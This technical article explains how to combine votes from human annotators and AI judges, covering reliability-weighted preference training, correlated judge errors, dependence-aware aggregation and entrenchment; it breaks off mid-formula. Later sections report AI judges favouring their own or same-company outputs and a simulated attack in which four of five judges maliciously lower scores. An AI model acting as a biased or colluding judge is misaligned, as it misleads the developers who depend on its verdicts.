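In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) published a method that uses estimated skill both to choose the labels and to weight the loss. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* calls it Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It works as follows:

1. Treat each vote as A, B or a tie, and assume that every pair has a latent (hidden) true preference of the same three kinds. Use Dawid and Skene's algorithm to estimate that preference and each annotator's confusion matrix.
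2. Give each annotator a reliability score, which is the average of how often they vote correctly when the true preference is A, B or a tie. Someone who guesses at random among the three scores about .33.
3. Label the pair with the most probable preference. If that is a tie, drop the pair.
4. Measure how far the reliable annotators agree. Ignore tie votes, add up the reliability scores on each side, and let P be one side's share of the total. Agreement is s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity.
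5. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where tanh is an S-shaped function and λ (lambda) is a scaling constant.

Huang and colleagues set λ to 1, so the weight ranges only from .50 for an even split to .88 for unanimity. A unanimous pair therefore counts less than twice as much as an evenly divided one. The table gives an example with two annotators whose reliability is .75 and two whose reliability is .55.

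| Votes | Agreement (s) | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 1.00 | .88 |
| 3 to 1, a less reliable annotator dissents | .26 | .63 |
| 3 to 1, a more reliable annotator dissents | .13 | .57 |
| 2 to 2, the more reliable two against the others | .02 | .51 |
| 2 to 2, one of each on both sides | .00 | .50 |

The weight depends mainly on how many annotators agree and hardly at all on which ones, partly because the method adds up their reliability scores instead of the log-odds of those scores. Most of the 227 annotators in MultiPref scored between .5 and .8, so one annotator rarely counts even 1.5 times as much as another. Skill can have more influence in steps 1 to 3, where the algorithm uses the full confusion matrices.

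Lowering a pair's weight only slows the model's move towards certainty, so it also doesn't teach the model that people are divided. RE-PO's loss instead puts weight on both possible labels. With a weight of 0.64 on the annotator's choice and 0.36 on the other label, the loss is smallest when the model gives the annotator's choice a 64% chance.

### Results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the helpfulness votes in MultiPref and in 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They combined RGPO with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, and compared each combination with the same method trained on unweighted votes. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, using the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the AI judge's bias toward long answers. They also tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts. The table gives the results for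 DPO and SimPO, without and with RGPO.

| Data and model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | DPO | 35.55% → 38.30% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Llama | SimPO | 60.45% → 63.29% | 36.1% → 37.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | DPO | 50.82% → 51.95% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | SimPO | 73.09% → 80.05% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | DPO | 28.78% → 31.82% | 35.0% → 36.7% |
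| HelpSteer2, Llama | SimPO | 28.62% → 40.32% | 6.1% → 26.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | DPO | 44.34% → 46.42% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | SimPO | 31.01% → 38.46% | 56.7% → 64.9% |

With IPO included, the length-controlled win rate rose in all 12 comparisons and the Arena-Hard score rose in 10. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share data and models, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

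Some of RGPO's biggest gains came where preference training without it had made the model worse. Llama scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before this training. SimPO on HelpSteer2 lowered its score to 6.1%, and adding RGPO raised it only to 26.1%. With DPO and RGPO on the same data, Llama scored 36.7%, still slightly below where it started.

### Skill weights or fewer disputed pairs

RGPO also changes which pairs the model trains on. The share of pairs dropped as ties rose from 12% with unweighted votes to 29% with RGPO on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. The RGPO models therefore trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. The missing pairs were mostly ones on which people disagreed, which a developer could drop without estimating anyone's skill.

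Huang and colleagues switched off parts of the method for Llama with DPO on MultiPref, which gives a rough idea of where the gain comes from.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Loss weights only | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels and more dropped pairs | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.6% |

The estimated labels and dropped pairs account for 1.9 of the 2.75 points gained on AlpacaEval 2. Adding loss weights contributes another 0.8 points. Used alone, loss weights add only 0.2 points, and on Arena-Hard they do slightly worse than plain DPO. So at most about a third of the gain comes from weighting the loss, and those weights reflect agreement more than skill.

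Other results cast further doubt on the contribution of the loss weights. When Huang and colleagues used the agreement score itself as the weight, which gives evenly divided pairs a weight of zero, the win rate was 35.54%, no better than plain DPO. They also raised λ from 2.5 to 3, which lowers the weight of a unanimous pair only from .69 to .66 and leaves an even split at .50. Yet the win rate rose from 36.40% to 39.08%, almost as large a change as the whole gain from RGPO. Such a small adjustment to the weights probably can't have had that effect, so much of the rise is likely to be noise. The researchers report a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

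The estimated labels are harder to assess because the published comparison changes both the labels and the number of dropped pairs. Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that removed votes annotators had marked as guesses or not confident. It reached 36.08% on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.2% on Arena-Hard, where its gain was about half of RGPO's. But it removed only 1,712 of 41,844 votes (4%), so it doesn't show what dropping as many pairs as RGPO did would have achieved.

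HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, which is a further reason to doubt that skill explains the gains. Huang and colleagues used a vote's position in the list in place of the annotator's identity, treating all the first votes as one person's, all the second votes as another's, and so on. These six artificial annotators got reliability scores from .48 to .70. The positions may differ systematically, as the researchers argue, for example in how high their ratings are, but they can differ for reasons unrelated to skill. If a project asks for extra votes only when the first few annotators disagree, for instance, the later positions will contain mostly hard pairs and look unreliable. Gains on this dataset are therefore better evidence for dropping and softening disputed labels than for trusting skilled people more.

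AI judges scored both benchmarks, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the trained models' answers. The judges also add noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that one AI judge changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts when asked again with identical settings, while another changed 5% to 10%. In rankings of ten models on three benchmarks, two to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate because the benchmarks had too few prompts. Qwen's fall from 78.2% to 77.1% corresponds to five or six of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. That drop and several of the gains are too small to show whether RGPO helped or did harm.

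To test whether skill estimates help, a developer could train three versions of the model on MultiPref, each with several random seeds. One would use RGPO's labels and drop the pairs it treats as ties. Another would use unweighted votes and drop the same number of pairs, starting with the closest votes. The last would run RGPO after shuffling the annotators' identities, so that its reliability scores no longer matched individual annotators. If all three did equally well with human judges, the skill estimates would not have improved the model.

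Dropping disputed pairs may explain most of the gain, but it also discards differences in taste. In one MultiPref pair, for example, two annotators preferred one list of ways to keep food warm and two preferred the other.

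## Testing whether judges make the same mistakes

Most of the methods so far assume that judges make mistakes independently. The log-odds rule adds up their votes as separate pieces of evidence, so if two judges tend to fail on the same questions, it counts some of that evidence twice.

Suppose two AI judges, each right 80% of the time, label a dose safe, and a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time labels it unsafe. Both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all three make mistakes independently, the AI verdicts multiply the odds that the dose is safe by 4 × 4 = 16, and the pharmacist's verdict divides them by 9, so the chance that the dose is safe is 64%. Now suppose the AI judges are both wrong on 10.4% of questions, instead of the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent. They are then both right on 70.4%, so their agreement multiplies the odds by only 70.4/10.4, or about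 6.8, and the chance that the dose is safe falls to 43%.

The AI judges are as skilled as before, but each should now get a weight of 0.96 instead of 1.39. Scoring each judge separately on gold questions can't detect this, because the scores don't show which questions the judges got wrong together.

### The effective number of votes

To measure how far two judges' mistakes coincide, a developer can write down a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one, and compute the correlation between the two lists. If each judge is wrong on a share e of the questions and both are wrong on a share b, the correlation is

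r = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e))

The error correlation r is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges who fail on exactly the same questions. For the two AI judges above, r is (0.104 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.4.

For a panel of k judges, let r be the average correlation over all pairs. The effective number of votes is then

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for people who resemble one another, such as neighbours. If each judge's record of errors has variance v, the average of k independent records has variance v/k. A correlation of r between the records raises this to v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have this same variance.

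Nine judges with r = .391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × .391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five such judges are equivalent to 1.95 votes, and adding more judges with the same r could never raise the total above 1/.391, or 2.56.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a beta-binomial model to calculate the panel's accuracy, which the effective number doesn't directly give. In the model, each question has its own probability q that a vote on it is right, and votes on the same question are independent given q. Across questions, q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judges' average skill, s = 1/r − 1, and r is the correlation. The higher the correlation, the more questions there are on which nearly everyone is right or nearly everyone is wrong. The table applies the model to judges who are each right 70% of the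 time.

| Judges | Effective votes if r = .4 | Majority is right, independent judges | Majority is right, r = .4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| 9 | 2.14 | 90.1% | 73.6% |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 100% | about 75% |

Yang and colleagues tested the model on panels made by asking one AI judge the same question several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, and predictions corrected for correlation by 0.8. They estimated the correlation, r, from the panels' own votes, which helps the fit. It was between .94 and .97 for four Qwen3 models and around .7 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of .95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for one vote.

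### Nine models with two effective votes

The correlation of .391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

Three of the datasets have labels from 100 people for every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli took the most common human label as correct and sampled 1,000 items from each of these three datasets, with equal numbers of low, moderate and high human disagreement items. The fourth test used 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench.

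For comparison, Kohli simulated a panel in which each judge had the same error rates as in the real panel but made mistakes independently of the others. The simulation used separate error rates for easy, medium and hard items to account for some items being hard for all the judges.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Simple majority | Prediction for independent judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
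| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The panel beat its average member, which was right on 67.5% of MNLI items. But it was no better than its best member on MNLI and clearly worse on SNLI. Picking the best judge after seeing the results slightly exaggerates that judge's skill, though luck can't explain a lead of 6.5 points over 1,000 items.

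Unanimous verdicts were also wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges had made independent errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

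Reweighting the judges hardly helped. Weights based on accuracy reached 72.2% on MNLI, and Dawid and Skene's algorithm reached 70.7%, which was lower than a simple majority vote. Kohli also tried weights that account for correlations between judges. These raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI.

The result for accuracy weights is weaker evidence against skill weighting than it seems. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so any five judges outweighed the other four. The weights could break the 11 tied votes but could not overturn a majority, and log-odds weights for three-way questions couldn't have either. The result therefore doesn't show how weighting would work on a panel that mixes strong and weak judges.

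### Shared mistakes or minority readings

Kohli's measure of shared mistakes depends on the most common human label being correct. All nine judges got the same 51 MNLI items wrong, but on 22 of those, fewer than half the people chose the most common label. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's "wrong" answer. Some of these answers may be reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared mistakes, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

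Kohli also estimates that a panel of ten people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same three datasets. This comparison favours people, partly because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from the 100 available for each item, so the simulated people could not copy one another. It also favours them because the majority label counts as correct, even if most people misread the sentence in the same way.

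All four tests asked judges to choose between fixed labels, so correlations could be higher or lower when judges review code or grade essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that judges also make the same mistakes when they score answers on a scale. On at least five of seven datasets, every pair of AI judges agreed with each other more than the best judge agreed with the reference labels.

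### Models from different companies

Choosing judges from different companies did not increase the number of effective votes when Kohli tried it. A group made up of the best judge from each of the seven model families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 that groups of seven averaged. On MNLI, pairs from the same company had an error correlation of about .44, compared with .39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, at .60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

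A much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), helps explain this. It covered 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

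Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. Sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while two models each being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by 13.5 points. This complicates weighting judges by skill, because the judges who get the most weight are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

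Some of this agreement may have causes other than flaws in the models. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and when the answer key is mistaken, accurate models will agree on an answer it marks wrong. Whatever the cause, a developer who treats the models' agreement as independent confirmation will be overconfident.

Using judges from different model families may still help on some tasks. In a study of ten AI judges described below, correlations between judges from different companies were almost as strong as those between Anthropic's models for judging relevance (.375 against .400), but only about a third as strong for assessing summaries (.111 against .316). So the developer has to measure the correlations on the task at hand and can't infer them from which companies made the judges.

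### Judges that overrate weaker models

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model as a judge, with its answers serving as the answer key for other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 5 of the 20 that the judge missed. On the other 15, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge 9 times. The judge marks those 9 answers correct and the 5 right answers wrong, so the weaker model scores 64. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 12 of the 20 that the judge missed, and shares 5 of the judge's wrong answers. It loses 12 points and gains 5, for a score of 83.

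If the developer used these scores to weight the two models as judges, the stronger one would get 2.8 times the weight of the weaker one, whereas their true accuracies imply a ratio of 5.4. An answer key written by an AI model therefore shrinks the measured differences in skill that the weights are supposed to reflect, and it most heavily penalizes judges that are better than the model that wrote it.

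### Weights that account for dependence

If the developer can estimate which judges tend to vote together, it can correct for that. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. For yes-or-no questions, let J_i be 1 if judge i votes yes and 0 otherwise. For each true answer, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

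exp(Σ h_i J_i + Σ W_ij J_i J_j)

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs. The number h_i describes how readily judge i votes yes. The coupling W_ij is positive if judges i and j tend to say yes together, negative if they tend not to, and zero if neither affects the other's vote.

In the simpler version of the model, the couplings are the same whether the true answer is yes or no. The pair terms then cancel when the developer applies Bayes' theorem, so the best rule is still a weighted vote. But the weights now account for repeated evidence, as with the two AI judges whose weights fell from 1.39 to 0.96.

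In the fuller version, the couplings depend on the true answer, so the best rule also adds points when particular pairs of judges agree. On one task, the judges' votes were nearly independent for bad summaries but closely linked for good ones, so agreement gave evidence about a summary's quality beyond what each vote showed separately.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both versions with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek as judges. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was correct. The researchers estimated the couplings and other parameters from the votes alone, using the same kind of alternating calculation as Dawid and Skene.

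| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | .804 | .820 | .899 | .912 |
| Toxicity | .695 | .694 | .780 | .792 |
| Summaries | .561 | .737 | .806 | .801 |

These gains are large, but part of them may come from correcting a standard that the judges shared. About half the summaries were correct, so a majority vote that is right only 56% of the time does little better than a coin flip. Ten capable models probably did so badly because most of them leaned towards the same answer. Similarly, a comment counted as toxic only if at least half of the human annotators called it toxic, and for a quarter of the sampled comments, only 25% to 50% did. If most AI judges called those comments toxic, they would make the same mistakes. A developer with some trusted answers could correct such a lean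 by requiring more yes votes, without modelling pairs of judges.

### Separating quality from length and style

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of shared mistakes. They assume that a judge's score reflects the answer's quality, the judge's own noise, and one or more hidden confounders, such as a shared preference for long answers. An earlier version, *From Many Voices to One*, appeared at a workshop in 2025.

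The method first estimates how the judges' scores vary together. It then separates a few direct links between particular judges from a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges at once. One of those factors should be quality. The method assumes quality is the strongest factor and weights each judge by how closely the judge's scores follow it.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues added two simple programs, which scored answers by features such as length, to a group of ten AI judges and two people. On the strongest factor, Mistral 7B had a loading (strength of connection) of .80, while one of the programs had only .10. On the second factor, that program had .74 and the small model Gemma 3 1B had .60, while most other judges were near zero. The method had apparently detected that Gemma was rewarding length.

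A bad judge can be useful because its scores show how much of the other judges' scores comes from the same bias. The two people had loadings of only .34 on the "quality" factor, lower than five of the AI models. Individual people are noisy, which could explain the low loadings, but the factor could also partly reflect a taste that the AI models share.

On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE had the lowest error of the methods tested. Its best-known result is a 26.8% reduction in error relative to majority voting, which is a poor way to combine numbers. Relative to a simple average on the same dataset, the reduction is about 9%. For classification and preferences, Zhao and colleagues tested two versions. CARE-SVD uses only how pairs of judges vary together. CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once quality and the confounder are known, and uses how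 all three groups vary together.

| Dataset | Simple majority | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | .517 | .546 | .580 | .564 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | .691 | .735 | .778 | .749 |
| PKU, better answer | .701 | .551 | .691 | .779 |
| PKU, safer answer | .698 | .548 | .690 | .731 |
| SHP (human preferences) | .626 | .612 | .543 | .695 |
| Summaries | .600 | .705 | .695 | .814 |

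Dawid and Skene's algorithm scored 15 percentage points lower than a simple majority on both PKU datasets. CARE-SVD also did worse than a simple majority on three of the six datasets. One likely reason is that quality isn't always the strongest shared influence on judges' scores. When Zhao and colleagues simulated a confounder stronger than quality, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but they had given it the correct grouping of judges and some labelled examples.

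### Why the results differ

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel, and that methods like CARE face the same limit. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because Kohli tested neither CARE nor an Ising model. The effective number describes a simple average of the judges' errors, so it doesn't limit what a developer can learn from the pattern of votes, especially if some judges reveal a bias that the others share.

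The panels also differed in how much there was to correct. If all judges have the same skill and every pair has the same correlation, correcting for dependence lowers every weight equally, so the panel's confidence falls but the same answer wins. Kohli's panel was fairly close to this case on MNLI. Zhao and colleagues used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which probably differed more in skill and in their biases. Simple majority voting also left more room for improvement in both sets of experiments.

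The baselines also differ, since Kohli compared the panel with its best member, whereas the results for the Ising models and CARE compare one way of pooling votes with another. An increase from .820 to .912 is an improvement in pooling, but one of the ten judges might have reached .912 alone.

*VoirDire* calls for similar caution. It reports that accuracy rose by 5.5 to 10.1 percentage points on six yes-or-no and preference tasks when panels grew to their full size, but the smallest panels had only two judges, and the first few judges added should help most. On one set of research paper scores, the larger panel did worse.

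Both corrections need a lot of data. With ten judges, a model that treats them as independent has 21 parameters. The Ising model has 66 if the couplings are the same for both answers and 111 if they differ. With twenty judges, the Ising model with different couplings for each answer has 421. Balasubramanian and colleagues used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items for their main results.

Trusted answers are still necessary in practice. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset to choose CARE's settings, or 750 items in a dataset of 5,000. Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned their settings by hand for the best performance. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that a larger panel can add information but also uses up labelled data that the developer needs for fitting and checking the method. A correction that uses 750 trusted answers should have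 to outperform the best single judge.

### Losing on accuracy but giving better probabilities

A panel can be less accurate than its best member and still be more useful, because the vote split shows which verdicts to trust. These are Kohli's MNLI results for the 889 items on which the judges chose at most two of the three labels.

| Vote | Items | Majority was right | Prediction for independent judges |
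|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% | nearly 100% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Assuming that judges err independently gives a developer badly wrong probabilities, as the last column shows. The developer can instead use the third column, which shows how often past verdicts with the same split were right, and report 79% for a vote of 8 to 1.

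The best judge on MNLI, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. If it gives only verdicts, the developer has to assign each one the same 71.8% chance of being right, and those forecasts have a log loss of about 0.59. The panel's accuracy was practically the same, but forecasts based on how its votes split have a log loss of about 0.52. A single judge that gives only verdicts would have to be right about 78% of the time to match that. So the panel could be several points less accurate than its best member and still provide better probabilities.

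This is the sound part of Li's argument for keeping weak judges, although an extra judge can make the probabilities worse if the developer has only a few hundred trusted answers for calibration. A single judge may also be able to provide confidence estimates, and the developer should calibrate those before concluding that a panel is worth the cost.

### A test that a developer can run

The following test needs trusted answers and a spreadsheet or a short program.

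1. **Collect shared gold questions.** Every judge should answer the same questions, drawn from the kind of work the panel will do. In Kohli's data, the effective number settled down after 200 to 300 items. The answer key should not come from a model on the panel or a close relative. For preference pairs, ask each AI judge in both orders, as Sun and colleagues did.

2. **Compute the correlations.** Correlate the mistakes of every pair of judges and use the average to calculate the effective number of votes. Look at the individual pairs too. An average of .3 could mean that every pair overlaps a little or that the panel contains several near-copies. Kohli advises caution if the effective number is less than half the number of judges. That is a strict rule for large panels, since nine judges fail it once r exceeds .125.

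3. **Allow for difficulty.** Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard, using human disagreement or another measure that doesn't depend on the AI judges. Within each group, shuffle each judge's mistakes among the questions and compute the average correlation again. Repeat this a thousand times or more. In Kohli's test on MNLI, the shuffled correlations averaged .06, far below the actual .391. If the actual correlation is no higher than the shuffled ones, shared difficulty may be the whole explanation.

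4. **Read the shared mistakes.** Pick out the questions that most judges got wrong and look for a common cause, such as a preference for long answers or an ambiguous instruction. On MNLI, "contradiction" accounted for about half of the confusions on items that all nine judges got wrong, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the sample. A clearer prompt may fix such a problem more cheaply than new weights. If the judges are right and the answer key is wrong, correct the key and repeat the calculation.

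5. **Compare the alternatives on new questions.** Use one set of questions to choose the best judge and set the weights, and another to compare that judge with a simple majority, log-odds weights and any correction for dependence. This takes more data than measuring the correlation. If two methods give different verdicts on 10% of questions, the developer needs about 900 new questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy. If the application needs probabilities, compare log loss as well.

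6. **Change the panel or the weights.** If one judge does as well as the panel on both measures, use that judge and spend the savings on people or on programs that check answers directly. If the panel is better but some judges are near-copies, keep one of them or divide the weights within the group. For m judges of similar skill with correlation r, dividing each log-odds weight by 1 + (m − 1)r is a reasonable approximation. It gives the two AI judges in the dose example 0.99 each, close to the exact 0.96.

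7. **Repeat the test after every model update.** A new version may be more accurate and also more similar to the rest of the panel. Its own accuracy score would show only the improvement.

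## Preventing self-reinforcing weights and manipulation

A judge's score is a good basis for a weight only if the judge can't influence the standard used for scoring. Trusted answers are expensive, so a developer may instead score judges by how often they agree with the panel's final verdict. A judge with a lot of weight then helps set the standard. This can lead to entrenchment, in which having weight helps a judge keep or gain weight. Similarly, Belgian politicians who owed their seats to plural voting could delay its abolition. Judges, or the people who run the panel, may also manipulate the scores.

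### A judge who decides alone

Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but one starts with enough weight to decide alone. A lucky score on a short test of gold questions could cause this. The panel's verdict is always that judge's vote, so that judge agrees with the verdict 100% of the time. The other two each agree with the verdict 58% of the time, because their vote and the verdict are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

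If the developer treats these figures as skill, the Bayesian weights after 100 questions are 4.62 for the deciding judge and about 0.32 for each of the others. The deciding judge still outvotes the others combined, so the panel is right 70% of the time, compared with 78.4% under a simple majority.

The loss can be much larger, and the agreement scores can't be used to detect it. They are the same if the deciding judge is right only 60% of the time and the other two are right 90% of the time.

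| Skill of the deciding judge | Skill of the other two | Agreement with the verdict | Panel is right | Simple majority would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 100%, 58%, 58% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 60% | 90% | 100%, 58%, 58% | 60% | 91.8% |

Independent gold questions avoid the problem because a judge's weight has no effect on the answer key. In the first case, all three judges would score about 70% and get equal weights. If a judge scored too high or too low by chance, the next test would also tend to correct it, whereas agreement scores make the error persist.

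A correctly specified latent-truth model can also avoid it, because it relies on how often the judges agree with each other rather than with the verdict. In the first case, every pair agrees on 58% of questions and disagrees on 42%, a difference of 0.16. The three-judge formula then gives each judge a reliability of 0.4, or a skill of 70%. The EM algorithm can still get stuck if it starts from the deciding judge's votes, because it will estimate that judge's skill at 100%. Trying several starting points and comparing how well the results fit should reveal this, given enough data. With 1,000 questions, the votes would typically be about 13,000 times as probable under equal skills of 70% as under the stuck solution. With 100 questions, they would be only about 2.6 times as probable.

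A cheaper remedy is to leave out a judge's own vote when scoring that judge. On questions where the other two agree, the deciding judge matches them 64% of the time. The new log-odds weights are about 0.57 for the deciding judge and 0.32 for each of the others, so the other two can now outvote it. This works here because the judges are independent. If the other two copied the deciding judge, leaving out its vote would change nothing. Paying judges for agreement encourages this copying, because predicting the deciding judge's vote pays more than voting honestly.

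Agreement scores can also fail by raising everyone's weight to the maximum. This happened in Beskorovainyi's simulation of product labels, and again with AI judges in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which used five small models to score answers from 0 to 10. After each round, a judge's weight rose if its score was within 5 points of the panel's weighted average, and fell if it was further away.

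That test is far too easy to pass. One of the five judges tended to give worse answers higher scores (its correlation with a reference measure of quality was −.49), but its scores were on average only 2.1 points from the consensus, so its weight would usually have gone up. When four of the five judges maliciously lowered their scores, the average reward for answers fell by 52.2% with these weights and by 52.1% with a plain average. Tian and colleagues suggest adding occasional tasks with stronger supervision, which would work like gold questions.

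Without an attack, the median of the five scores had a correlation of .75 with the reference measure, compared with .58 for the plain average. A median limits the influence of one bad judge without estimating anyone's skill. It can't help when most judges are malicious, and it did slightly worse than the average under the same attack.

### AI models that rank one another

In a mutual ranking, AI models judge one another's answers, and the judgments of higher-ranked models get more weight. Peer Rank, which Ruosen Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example. It bases each model's weight as a judge on the share of comparisons its answers win, then recomputes the ranking with the new weights, repeating this until the ranking stabilizes. The premise is that a model that writes better answers is probably also a better judge.

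Suppose models A and B share a style, and both prefer answers in that style to model C's 70% of the time. C prefers its own answers to theirs 70% of the time, and no judge has a preference between A's answers and B's. Suppose also that users like C's answers best.

| Judge | Win rate for A | Win rate for B | Win rate for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 70% |

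With equal weights, A and B each win 53.3% of their comparisons and C wins 43.3%. If weights are proportional to win rates and the developer repeats the calculation until nothing changes, A and B rise to 54.5% and C falls to 40.9%. The starting weights make no difference here, so C ends up last even if it starts with all the weight.

A steeper rule brings entrenchment back, and the outcome then depends on which model had the weight at the beginning. If the lowest-ranked model gets no weight, C loses its vote after the first round and its win rate drops to 30%. But if C starts with all the weight under the same rule, A and B tie for last place, and C decides alone from then on.

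Stopping models from judging their own answers makes things worse in this example. Only B would judge A against C, only A would judge B against C, and only C would judge A against B. A and B would each win 60% of their comparisons, and C only 30%. If the developer also excluded votes on models with a style similar to the judge's, no model would be left to compare C with A or B.

There is good evidence that AI judges can favour their own outputs. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's about 25% higher, though they thought the data too limited to be conclusive. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. These models are old, but a much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues in 2025 also found that judges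 overrated models from their own company.

A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models were more often right to prefer their own answers, but when their answers were wrong, they showed more bias towards them than weaker models did. A mutual ranking gives the top models the most weight, so it would be hardest to correct on the questions those models get wrong. Before using a mutual ranking, a developer should compare it with human votes or gold questions on at least a sample of the work.

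### How Community Notes measures agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, has faced both entrenchment and manipulation on a large scale. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and others rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter, and Meta now uses a similar algorithm.

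A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide. Instead, the algorithm looks for notes that people with different viewpoints both find helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022) gives the formula it uses to predict a rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

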